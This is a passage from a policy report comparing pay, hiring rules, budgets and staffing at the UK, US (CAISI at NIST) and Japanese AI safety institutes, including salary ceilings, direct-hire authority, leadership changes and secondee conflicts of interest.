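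The institute's budget was probably about $80 million (£63 million) a year, based on ABC News's comparison with the American centre. If the institute employed 100 technical specialists, all on the Level 7 salary of £145,000, they would cost about £16.7 million a year including pension contributions but before payroll taxes, or roughly a quarter of the budget. The true figure is likely to be lower, since many earn less. The institute also has to pay for other staff, research grants and a great deal of computing, but its budget does not appear to make the pay ceiling necessary.

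There is much less evidence of a staffing gap. The institute does not publish how many funded posts it has failed to fill, or say whether it has a headcount cap. The Commission's list of appointments omits people who accepted an offer and then withdrew, which would be the most useful information here. The best evidence may be the business case, in which the ministry told its regulator that it could not recruit the staff it needed through the normal process. A ministry that wants an exception has a reason to exaggerate the problem, but the Commission, which could have refused, expanded the arrangement.

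### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had hosted the institute since 2023. The department's science and innovation work went to an enlarged business ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

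In August Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, complained that the destination of the old department's teams "remains unconfirmed", according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). In September three ministers set out how the department would be divided in a letter. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that they placed the institute in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that combines the prime minister's office with the core of the Cabinet Office. Some of the old department's staff still did not know where they would work.

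The institute has been slow to update its website. At the end of November, even the page for de Zoete and Burnikell's letter to Burnham still listed the institute under the department he had abolished.

Parliament's arrangements add to the confusion. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Onwurah on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, is addressed to the AI minister at both the Cabinet Office and the business ministry because he serves in both. By October, a committee named after the business ministry was holding hearings on AI safety. It can examine the institute's work, but its name does not reliably show who employs the institute's staff. The Cabinet Office, the institute's new host, announced Leung's change of role in September.

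Neither the July announcement nor Koopman's report of the ministers' letter covers the institute's pay or hiring terms. In late November, the careers page still listed the same mix of base salary and technical talent allowance, the same pension rate and the same nationality rules. This suggests that the terms had not changed, but the page also names the wrong ministry, so it may be out of date in other ways. Governments usually let staff keep their terms when a team moves between ministries, at least at first.

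The two-year limit and the approval threshold still apply in the new ministry, the Cabinet Office, because it has to follow the same 2010 Act and answers to the same Commission. The class approvals are less certain to apply, because the Commission agreed them with a department that no longer exists. If they did not carry over, the institute would need the Commission's consent for each new researcher above the threshold until the Cabinet Office obtained its own approvals.

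## The United States: pay and hiring at NIST

CAISI's researchers are federal employees, and federal law limits what NIST can pay them. The centre advertised technical posts at $120,579 to $195,200 in both January and December 2025. The top of that range is almost the same as UK AISI's ceiling of £145,000 (about $195,000). But CAISI has a much smaller budget and employs only American citizens, and by the end of September 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

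### Career paths and pay bands

Most American civil servants are on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. NIST has its own system instead, the Alternative Personnel Management System. It divides jobs into career paths, such as scientific work or administration, and each path into a few broad pay bands.

NIST's *Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist* advertised the December 2025 post in scientific bands IV and V. In an advertisement for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, NIST asks for a year of experience equivalent to General Schedule grade 12 for band IV and grade 14 for band V, so the two bands together cover roughly grades 13 to 15.

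Broad pay bands let managers negotiate salaries. On the General Schedule, a researcher moves up one step at a time, mostly based on time served, and needs a promotion to reach the next grade. NIST can start a strong candidate well above the bottom of a band and then link raises to performance. UK AISI has similar freedom because it can vary its allowance within a level.

But NIST still has to use the government's job classifications, so the AI research scientist is officially an "IT Specialist". Applicants to the Frontier Assessment team need IT-related experience that demonstrates four competencies, one of which is customer service. Education alone does not qualify anyone, so a new PhD helps only if the research counts as experience. NIST took these requirements from the federal Office of Personnel Management, and another federal agency hosting the institute would probably have faced similar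 ones.

### The federal ceiling

The advertised maximum of $195,200 was the government-wide pay limit for most career staff in 2025. The law ties this limit to level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. A 1% federal pay rise in January 2026 raised the limit to $197,200. Applying the same rise to the whole advertised range gives about $121,800 to $197,200 for 2026.

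The limit applies to salary including locality pay, which is added in cities where other employers pay more. Locality pay is higher in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are located, so researchers in CAISI's San Francisco office reach the limit sooner than those in its Washington office. The benchmark for safety researchers at the two companies is $300,000 to $500,000. A CAISI researcher at the 2026 limit earns 34% less than the bottom of that range and 61% less than the top.

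Other estimates of the pay gap are similar. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the pay cap for the great majority of government workers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. That would be about $390,000, although this is total compensation, which normally includes equity. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of federal pay scales higher than that cap, at around $250,000, but this is close to a cabinet secretary's salary and NIST cannot normally offer it to a researcher.

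Neither CAISI nor NIST can raise the ceiling, but Congress can, and it has already allowed one exception. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce can appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals at NIST without following the usual laws on appointment and pay. Their salaries cannot exceed the vice president's official rate, about $290,000 in 2026. The power covers at most 15 people and expires on 9 August 2027, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Hiring Critical Technical Experts*.

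These 15 places are for the whole of NIST, which also works on encryption, computer chips and many kinds of physical measurement. It is unclear whether CAISI has any of them. They could significantly help a small centre recruit. A researcher with a company offer of $300,000 who took one of these places would give up about $10,000 a year in salary instead of $103,000, though the loss of equity might still be large.

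Congress has considered extending and widening the exception. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre 15 places of its own on the same terms. A Senate bill would extend NIST's power through 2035, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. If neither passes, the power will expire in August 2027, leaving NIST with no special pay rate for AI researchers.

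### Direct-hire authority

Federal agencies normally have to rate and rank applicants, and give preference to military veterans, before a manager can choose one. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip these steps for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. NIST used it to recruit for the US AI Safety Institute and later for CAISI. The human resources office sends the hiring manager the names of all applicants who meet the minimum qualifications, and the manager can choose any of them.

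NIST already had a broad form of direct-hire authority by 2019, when it marked senior scientific and engineering positions in bands III to V as a "critical shortage" (ExecutiveGov, 2019). This was one clear advantage of NIST as a host, because it did not have to negotiate the authority for its new institute, whereas UK AISI's ministry had to negotiate class approvals.

The shortage finding is also weak evidence of a shortage in AI specifically. NIST made the finding in 2019, four years before the government announced the institute, and it covered scientists and engineers in general. The newer advertisements refer to a "severe shortage of candidates" in the occupations concerned, but don't give the number of unfilled posts or failed searches at the centre. NIST can't legally use the faster process without a shortage finding, so it has good reason to make one wherever it plausibly can.

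Much of the ordinary hiring process remains. NIST still advertises the posts and checks candidates' suitability for federal employment, and new staff must pass a drug test. They must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards, which could be awkward for someone who owns shares in an AI company. NIST must give priority to well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs elsewhere in government. To count as well qualified, they must score at least 85, so the process still involves some scoring.

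Some of the requirements seem a poor fit for researchers. For its CAISI posts, NIST reads only the first two pages of a résumé, which may not leave much room for a list of publications. It also invites applicants to answer four optional, unscored narrative questions and asks them to certify that they did so without help from a language model.

The jobs are temporary. NIST can extend an appointment to a maximum of four years without another competition, twice the normal limit for UK AISI's exceptions. Four years is long enough to build a testing programme and run it through several generations of models, but the researcher has no guarantee of a permanent post at the end.

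There is little evidence of how long direct hiring takes. NIST accepted applications for the December 2025 post for 25 days, from 4 to 29 December. It then had to check qualifications, choose a candidate and carry out pre-employment checks, and it does not give an average time from advertisement to start. People who filled in CAISI's separate expression-of-interest form still had to apply through the federal jobs website to be considered for this post. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring in outside AI experts as quickly as a national security crisis requires.

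NIST can hire more simply when Congress allows it. NIST's *Davis-Bacon Program Manager* advertised a post, at $149,913 to $187,093, in the office that administers subsidies for American chip factories. Candidates only had to email a résumé, because the CHIPS Act, which created the subsidies, let NIST appoint people without a competition. CAISI is also housed at NIST, but it has no law of its own and therefore no hiring power designed for it.

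### Researchers on other payrolls

CAISI can also borrow people. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits alongside federal jobs. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets federal agencies temporarily exchange staff with universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits.

The table compares these with the routes into federal employment.

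| Route | Who normally pays | Can pay exceed the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | NIST | No |
| Critical technical expert (15 places) | NIST | Yes, up to about $290,000 |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement | Home employer, with NIST refunding all, part or none | Yes, if the person stays on the home payroll |
| Guest researcher | Home employer or a grant | Yes |
| Non-profit partnership | The non-profit | Yes |

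Under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement, a professor who earns $250,000 can keep that salary while working at CAISI. The university and NIST negotiate how to share the cost. The professor could instead take a temporary federal appointment under the same Act, but would receive federal pay, subject to the ceiling.

The Act excludes for-profit companies, which is a serious limitation for an AI centre. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, much of the relevant expertise is in the leading AI companies. An OpenAI researcher who wants to spend a year at CAISI cannot come on loan under the Act and would usually have to resign. The exclusion avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a company's employee tests its models, but it keeps out people who know how the companies train them.

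The government can hire people from companies as temporary experts or consultants, but they cannot legally do work that regular employees already do. CAISI's regular employees evaluate AI models, so a consultant could advise on a difficult test but might not be able to join the team that runs it.

Guest researchers and non-profit staff are not federal employees, so the federal pay ceiling does not apply to them. CAISI can gain their expertise without paying their salaries, which is attractive because it has so little money. But it cannot promise a guest researcher's employer that the arrangement will last, and the employer can recall the researcher.

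### Why new staff were vulnerable in 2025

The Commerce Department appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and announced five more senior staff in April. One was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who became head of AI safety.

In March 2024 the technology site VentureBeat quoted anonymous sources who said that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment. They worried that his links to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, would compromise NIST's objectivity. It is unclear from these anonymous accounts how many staff shared this worry. Christiano took the job, and more than two years later Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* named him as an example of the centre's technical talent, which many consider among the strongest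 in Washington.

Federal employees typically start with a probationary or trial period of one or two years, during which an agency can dismiss them quickly and they have few rights to appeal. When the Trump administration began to cut the federal workforce in early 2025, nearly all of the institute's staff were on probation, because it had hired almost all of them from outside government within the previous 12 months. At an older laboratory that replaces a tenth of its staff each year, only about a tenth would be in their first year.

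In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them probationary. The dismissals could have nearly emptied the institute, but it "narrowly" avoided major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The new administration still left the institute out of an AI summit in Paris, and Kelly resigned in February.

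CyberScoop (2026) reported that by early 2026 NIST had lost more than 700 positions since President Trump took office, partly through resignations and voluntary departures. Its Information Technology Laboratory, which works on computing standards, had lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, leaving 289. CAISI reports directly to NIST's director, so these figures do not show how many CAISI staff left. But CAISI develops standards with colleagues elsewhere in NIST, and there are now fewer of them to work with.

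The cuts passed, but CAISI's newer recruits have less protection than the first ones. NIST told applicants in the older advertisement for the AI Safety Institute only that they might have to serve a trial period. It adds in later advertisements for CAISI, including one for the Agent Security team, that employment will end after the trial year unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". The clause follows an April 2025 executive order.

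Researchers used to keep the job unless a manager decided to dismiss them, but now they lose it unless an official decides to keep them, even if their work has been excellent and nobody has objected. The official can consider the agency's needs and the government's goals as well as performance. Someone who gave up unvested shares to join would have to trust that the centre's managers and priorities will still favour them a year later.

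### Changes of name and leadership

CAISI's managers and priorities have changed often. In May 2025 Axios reported that the institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but in June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Department of Commerce announced that the center would stay within NIST, so the new name did not affect its pay bands or direct-hire authority.

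The latest name came from a federal decision to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

The leadership changes in 2026 were more disruptive. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start and expected to name a replacement within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and Arvind Raman, NIST's director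 since 30 June, was running both organisations.

Burns's removal probably worries potential recruits more than Fall's resignation does. Many of the people best qualified to test advanced models work at the companies that make them. If someone can lose the director's post within a week because of a past job at Anthropic, other Anthropic staff might reasonably hesitate to apply for a job with a one-year trial. But Christiano, who once worked at OpenAI, has stayed through all these changes, so experience at an AI company does not always count against a candidate.

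In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, well before the reported plan to move its senior officials, according to the report that Reuters relayed in October. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics worry that closer ties to the White House could politicise the centre's findings, while others argue that the ties could bring more prominence and perhaps more money, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried.

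### The 2026 recruitment drive

CAISI was trying to grow at the start of 2026. In its December 2025 call for expressions of interest, it sought software engineers, AI researchers, specialists in cyber-security and biology, and experts in measurement, and described itself as a "startup within government". NIST created a careers page for the centre in February 2026.

By 30 September 2026 the hiring drive had stopped. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, which work on agent security, applied systems, chemical and biological risks, cyber-security, the assessment of advanced models, and partnerships. It describes each team as "not hiring at this time". The applied systems team still takes part in a National Academies research associateship programme, with application rounds in February and August.

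NIST does not explain the pause. The centre may have filled all the posts it could afford, or the administration may have wanted to decide the centre's future before hiring resumed. A lack of applicants seems less likely, because an employer that cannot find enough people usually keeps advertising. If applicants were not the problem, the centre's staffing gap in late 2026 was due to a lack of funded posts rather than vacancies it could not fill at $197,200.

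The pause may also hide a shortage of candidates that would reappear if the centre got more money. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told lawmakers that recruiting was difficult and that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

Every CAISI employee must be an American citizen, which further reduces the pool of candidates. UK AISI, by contrast, hires technical staff of almost any nationality. A Canadian researcher in San Francisco could work at OpenAI and might qualify for a job in London, but could not work at CAISI's San Francisco office.

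### Budget and headcount

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to September 2026, according to FedScoop. Because the sum did not rise with inflation or federal pay, the centre could afford slightly less each year.

A larger figure, $55 million, also appears in coverage of the 2026 appropriations law. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) divides it into $10 million for the centre and $45 million for other AI research at NIST. The $45 million might support useful work on measurement, but CAISI cannot count on it to pay its own researchers. Comparing the full $55 million with UK AISI's budget therefore greatly understates the funding gap between the two bodies.

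Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of the $10 million plus half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies upgrade their technology. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it lasts only two years. If the centre has to repay it from later budgets, it will have less to spend on salaries.

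The best public indication of CAISI's headcount is a July 2026 report in Transformer that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. UK AISI has about 250 people, so CAISI probably has about 80 at most. Eighty salaries at the bottom of the December 2025 range would cost $9.6 million, almost the entire appropriation, before benefits and computing. Either CAISI has well under 80 employees, or some of its staff are paid from other budgets.

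The House Science Committee's text could bring the centre more money. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and establish the centre in law for the first time, although only for five years. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Transformer, lawmakers had wanted to authorise more, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored legislation on the centre, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

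Doubling CAISI's budget would help but would not change its position very much. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale. Establishing the centre in law, even for only five years, might help recruitment in a way that money alone would not, because candidates for a four-year post would have more reason to believe the centre would last that long.

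The committee's text also lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre to another part of the department or make it a separate agency. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A move could give the centre more influence or better computing, but it would not by itself remove the federal pay ceiling. The centre could also lose NIST's pay bands and direct-hire authority unless Congress wrote equivalents into the law.

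### More duties for the same centre

President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, from national security evaluations to voluntary standards. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. In 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Every new agreement adds models to test, usually on a schedule the company controls.

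The centre's Frontier Assessment team needs people who can run machine-learning experiments, build testing software and brief officials. The Agent Security team looks for experience in building or attacking AI systems, or in cyber-security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must also assess foreign models, look for hidden "backdoors" in them, and represent American interests in international standards discussions. With fewer than 80 people, the centre probably has only a few specialists in each subject, so one resignation could interrupt a line of testing.

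An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which has a separate pay system for cyber specialists. The administration may have chosen these bodies for their security expertise rather than their staffing, but the order spares CAISI some work that its small team would have struggled to do.

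The administration also restricted what CAISI could publish. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to allow CAISI to publish its research where possible, after a report that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. Transformer confirms that CAISI had to stop publishing its assessments. The ban seems to have been partial, because NIST lists later work on a Chinese model released in August and draft guidance on testing that is open for comment until February 2027.

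Even a partial ban on publishing matters for recruitment. In December 2025 NIST listed research papers for publication as part of the applied systems team's work. A scientist may accept perhaps half the salary available elsewhere partly for the chance to publish findings that nobody else can produce, and UK AISI offers that chance more reliably. CAISI can still offer early access to models and influence on policy, but its influence has been uneven. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the government's decisions to restrict new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, although its staff had apparently tested at least one of Anthropic's.

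UK AISI's larger team seems to get more done than CAISI's. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This measure is imperfect because it covers only a few models, the companies decide what to include, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately. UK AISI had almost six times the funding, while the two bodies' ordinary pay ceilings were nearly the same, so the ceiling is unlikely to explain most of the difference in output.

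The House bill would expand the centre's work again. It covers nuclear and radiological threats as well as chemical and biological ones, and it would add support for standards for the security of data centres and computer hardware. None of the six teams' published descriptions mentions nuclear risks or hardware. To do this work well, the centre would need to create new posts or borrow specialists from other agencies.

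The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on any "talent or personnel gaps" that prevent the centre from doing its job, with recommendations on recruitment, fellowships and staff loans. The report could distinguish the jobs that CAISI cannot fill from those it cannot afford to create.

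## Japan: staffing through the IT promotion agency

Japan's AI Safety Institute is part of a public agency that employs its own staff and writes its own pay rules. In March 2026 the agency created a salary scale for the institute's specialists that reaches ¥20.55 million a year, nearly three times what a mid-career recruit might earn on the ordinary scale. But in early April the institute had only 31 staff, some of whom also held jobs elsewhere.

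### An agency outside the civil service

The host body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, has about 700 people and also works on cyber-security and digital skills. It is an incorporated administrative agency, a type of Japanese public body that is legally separate from the ministries but does public work, mostly with public money. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital policy, oversee it. The state supplied 74% of its budget, according to its pay report for the fiscal year to March 2026, *役職員の報酬・給与等について（令和７年度）*. The economy minister also grades the agency's performance, and the president's performance pay ranges from zero for the bottom grade to double for the top one.

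People who join the institute become employees of the agency, according to the institute's recruitment guide, *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025). They are not national civil servants, so civil service pay scales do not apply to them directly. The agency can pay more than the civil service, but it must publicly explain each year how its pay compares.

### Pay on the ordinary scale

The agency's staff pay rules, *職員給与規程* (2026), took their current form on 1 September 2026. They divide regular staff into six grades, from new recruits in grade 6 to department heads in grade 1, with base salaries from ¥192,500 to ¥555,400 a month. The agency takes previous work experience into account when it sets starting salaries.

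A 35-year-old engineer who joined in grade 3, the level of a chief or sub-group leader, might earn the following:

| Part of salary | Yen a month |
|---|---|
| Base salary (grade 3, step 20) | 329,000 |
| Duty allowance | 28,200 |
| Tokyo allowance (14% of the two sums above) | 50,008 |
| Allowance for work on government policy | 10,000 |
| **Total** | **417,208** |

The engineer would earn about ¥7.05 million a year, including two bonuses worth about ¥2.04 million together. The agency's model salary for a 35-year-old is ¥6.93 million, and the difference is the last allowance in the table. ¥7.05 million is about $47,000 or £35,000 at the rough rates used in a Japanese government comparison of AI institutes (¥150 to the dollar and ¥200 to the pound). UK AISI's lowest-paid technical recruits earn £65,000.

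Base pay rises slowly even for the best performers. The agency normally moves staff up four pay steps a year, and the best performers six. For the engineer in the example, four steps would add ¥6,100 to monthly base pay and six would add ¥9,400. An outstanding year would therefore earn an extra ¥3,300 a month, or about $22, although performance also affects bonuses and promotion.

A yearly index compares the agency's pay with that of civil servants of the same age, with 100 meaning equal pay. The agency scored 121.4 in fiscal 2025, but all the staff in the comparison work in Tokyo and 92% have degrees. Adjusting for region and education lowers the score to 105.3. In fiscal 2024 the scores were 114.6 and 100.4, according to the agency's *役職員の報酬・給与等について（令和６年度）*. Its ordinary pay was almost the same as that of comparable civil servants until 2025, when it moved slightly ahead.

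Managers gained the most from the change. The agency raised their duty allowances, and its model salary for a 50-year-old section head rose by 9%, compared with 4% for the 35-year-old. A group leader in grade 2 now receives a duty allowance of ¥129,100 a month, while an "expert" in the same grade receives ¥80,400, so a specialist on the ordinary scale still has a reason to move into management.

The agency justifies its pay by comparing it with private-sector pay, as a 2013 cabinet decision allows when public agencies compete with companies for recruits. Its regular staff earned 94.5% of the average at five large IT companies. This is a weak test for an AI institute, because the average for all employees at these companies shows little about what a good machine-learning researcher could earn.

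### A separate scale for AI specialists

Since 2021, well before the institute existed, the agency has been able to hire experts at higher pay for up to five years under its *特定任期付職員に関する規程* (2026). The current version has three pay steps, from ¥1.05 million to ¥1.43 million a month, plus an allowance of ¥51,800. The agency seems to have used such appointments rarely. Its pay report for fiscal 2025 lists only three "specially appointed" fixed-term staff, with an average age of 57 and average pay of ¥16.7 million, though it leaves out anyone not paid for the full year.

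On 3 March 2026 the agency adopted a pay scale for the AI Safety Institute alone, in the *特定任期付職員（AIセーフティ・インスティテュート専門職）に関する規程* (2026). The table compares it with the agency's other pay scales, including the one for ordinary fixed-term staff in the *任期付職員給与規程* (2026). The contract limits for ordinary fixed-term staff come from the *任期付職員就業規則* (2025).

| Type of employee | Pay | Contract |
|---|---|---|
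| Regular | ¥192,500–¥555,400 a month, plus allowances and bonuses | Until retirement age |
| Ordinary fixed-term | ¥261,000–¥675,000 a month, plus bonuses | Up to one year, renewable to four |
| Expert, any department | ¥1.05–¥1.43 million a month, plus ¥51,800 | Up to five years |
| AI Safety Institute specialist | ¥9.0–¥20.55 million a year | Up to five years |

The new scale has seven steps. Steps four to six, at ¥13.2 million, ¥15.3 million and ¥17.7 million, nearly match the three older expert salaries once the monthly allowance is included. The agency added one step above them and three below. The top salary rose by about 16%, but the lower steps may matter more, because they let the institute pay a good mid-career engineer ¥9 million to ¥12 million without treating the person as one of the agency's most senior experts. The engineer in the example above would earn 28% to 70% more,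 but would give up a permanent job and a retirement allowance.

The rules still define these specialists as people who also have supervisory duties. If the agency applies that definition strictly, it could exclude researchers who only want to run experiments.

There is no formal pay ceiling, since the president can set a different salary in special circumstances, but the president's own pay, ¥24.3 million in fiscal 2025, may act as one. A specialist on the top step already earns more than some of the agency's executives. The top step pays about $137,000 (£103,000), which is around 30% below the normal ceilings at UK AISI and CAISI and less than half the bottom of the benchmark for safety researchers at leading AI companies. It is more competitive locally, at more than twice the average salary in the five large Japanese IT companies.

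The new scale also compares well with pay for other public research jobs. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is one of the partner institutes whose results the AI Safety Institute uses. NICT's *公募情報 公募No. 2025R-107* advertised six posts for AI security researchers at ¥484,000 to ¥516,000 a month, with pay tied to the civil service. Its *公募情報 公募No. 2025T-109* offered ¥459,000 to ¥682,000 a month for a post comparing and evaluating AI models. The best-paid of these posts comes to about ¥8.2 million a year before any bonus, less than the bottom of the new scale. The AI Safety Institute could easily end up recruiting from the partners it depends on.

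### Who works at the institute

The recruitment guide lists 35 staff in December 2025, of whom 20 were full-time. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute, gives a figure of 31, including people with concurrent posts at the IT promotion agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The two counts may use different definitions, so the lower figure does not show that the institute shrank. Neither document breaks its total down into agency employees, officials, company secondees and part-time experts.

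The director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time. She researched AI at IBM before moving to the insurer Sompo Japan, and has led the institute since it opened in February 2024. In July 2026 she was still an executive at Sompo Japan and group chief data officer of its parent company, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The institute's overview and recruitment guide do not give her hours, pay or length of term. Her outside job is less of a problem than a post at a company that builds the most advanced models would be, because Sompo does not compete with those companies, but it still leaves the institute without a full-time head. In December 2025, one of her deputies was also running another of the agency's centres, while a second worked only for the institute.

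Individual experts can serve as specialist members, whom the institute pays by the hour. Members of its working groups, which cover subjects such as robotics and healthcare, are unpaid.

### Officials on loan from ministries

Twelve ministries and other government bodies take part in the institute. They can send an official to sit on a committee, give someone a concurrent post, or lend a person outright. In February 2026 the government began asking ministries for 13 officials, each for one or two years, to start between April and July. The plan in the Cabinet Office's draft divides them as follows:

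| Work | Officials |
|---|---|
| Safety guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification | 5 |
| Management, budgets, personnel and outside relations | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | 1 |
| Surveys of how people use and misuse AI | 1 |

Most of these jobs suit a capable official with no background in machine learning. Someone from the health ministry probably knows better than an AI researcher how a hospital could use a safety guideline. The ministries benefit too, because officials bring back what they learn, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party wants every ministry to train its own AI safety specialists.

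Rotation reduces continuity. If the 13 officials stayed for 18 months on average, about nine would leave each year, and a newcomer on a one-year loan might see only one guideline through from draft to publication. Turnover would do the most harm in the three security posts, where the work builds on knowledge of earlier attacks and trust between agencies. Model testing would suffer less if the institute gave that work to specialists on five-year contracts. There is no good evidence yet on how much rotation has harmed the institute's work.

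### Company secondees

The institute also takes secondees from companies, as its host agency has long done. In fiscal 2025, 52 company secondees worked the full year across the whole agency. Their pay averaged ¥9.3 million, slightly more than that of regular staff. Under the guide, secondments are usually full-time, but highly specialised people can come for two or three days a week.

The agency pays the secondee's employer at the agency's own rates. A company that pays its researcher more presumably has to cover the difference, so it must consider the secondment worth the cost.

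The guide lists several benefits for companies that second employees to the institute. The employee works with experts from many fields, can share new information with the company if confidentiality rules allow, and can propose public projects that the industry needs, though the institute decides whether to adopt them. Full-time secondees return to their company one day a month to report back and collect its requests.

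The main published safeguard bars a secondee's company from bidding for work on projects in which the secondee is directly involved, but the company can bid for the institute's other work. The same rule applies to people with concurrent or second jobs. In an office of about 30 people, a secondee could easily hear about a colleague's project before the institute invites bids, and it would then be up to the secondee not to mention it on the monthly visit to the company.

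Until recently the conflict was mostly commercial, because the institute wrote guidelines and bought tools from companies such as NEC but did not test advanced models before release. That is changing, as the institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025 and the government wants it to evaluate new products from companies with such agreements. The guide mentions no rule on which companies' models a secondee may test.

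### From 30 people to 200

On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for an institute of 200 people, comparable in size to Britain's, but set no deadline. On the same day her party called for staff to increase from 30 to 60 as a first step. The Cabinet Office's roadmap of April 2026 sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. Reports of a planned expansion to 200 therefore describe the prime minister's goal, but the published timetable goes only to 100.

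Even a staff of 60 would be hard to reach. If the ministries sent all 13 officials, the institute would have about 44 people and would need 16 more, as well as replacements for anyone who left. The Cabinet Office said in April that the institute was hiring AI engineers, mainly researchers. The institute's July overview gives no headcount, so it is unclear how many it has hired since or whether the ministries met that month's deadline. The overview does show that the seven teams of December 2025 have become three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification, which suggests a shift towards technical work.

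The institute's funding has grown much faster than its staff. The Cabinet Office lists ¥380 million for the institute in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in the one for fiscal 2025. The larger sum is about $59 million, nearly six times CAISI's annual appropriation. Besides salaries, it has to pay for evaluation tools, computing, preparations for a dedicated test facility, and robot safety research at another national institute. Hiring 29 new specialists at ¥12 million each would take up only about ¥350 million a year, or 4% of the total.

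A supplementary budget provides money only once, but a specialist's contract can last five years. The ruling party therefore asked for regular operating grants from the Cabinet Office and the economy ministry. It also asked for the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute's work, which requires a new law. In April the Cabinet Office was still planning to study both proposals. The July overview lists only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency as supervisors, although parts of it date from 2025.

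The party also asked for salaries above civil service levels. Because the institute is part of the agency, the agency could adopt the new scale by changing its own rules, which it did 74 days after the request. UK AISI's ministry had to persuade a regulator before it could recruit more freely, and CAISI would need an act of Congress to raise its general pay ceiling.

A lack of money, rather than the pay rules, probably kept the institute small. In April the Cabinet Office judged that the institute lacked the staff and equipment to build its own evaluation tools or test models itself, did not analyse models for backdoors, and relied on the results of partner institutes. It blamed a shortage of people and money. The Cabinet Office may have had a reason to be harsh, since it stood to gain a share of the supervision, but the figures support its assessment. The agency could already pay an expert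 more than ¥17 million a year, and five such experts would have used up almost a quarter of the ¥380 million. Before 2026, Japan's staffing gap seems to have been mainly in skills for which the institute had no funded post.

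## South Korea: staffing through a state research institute

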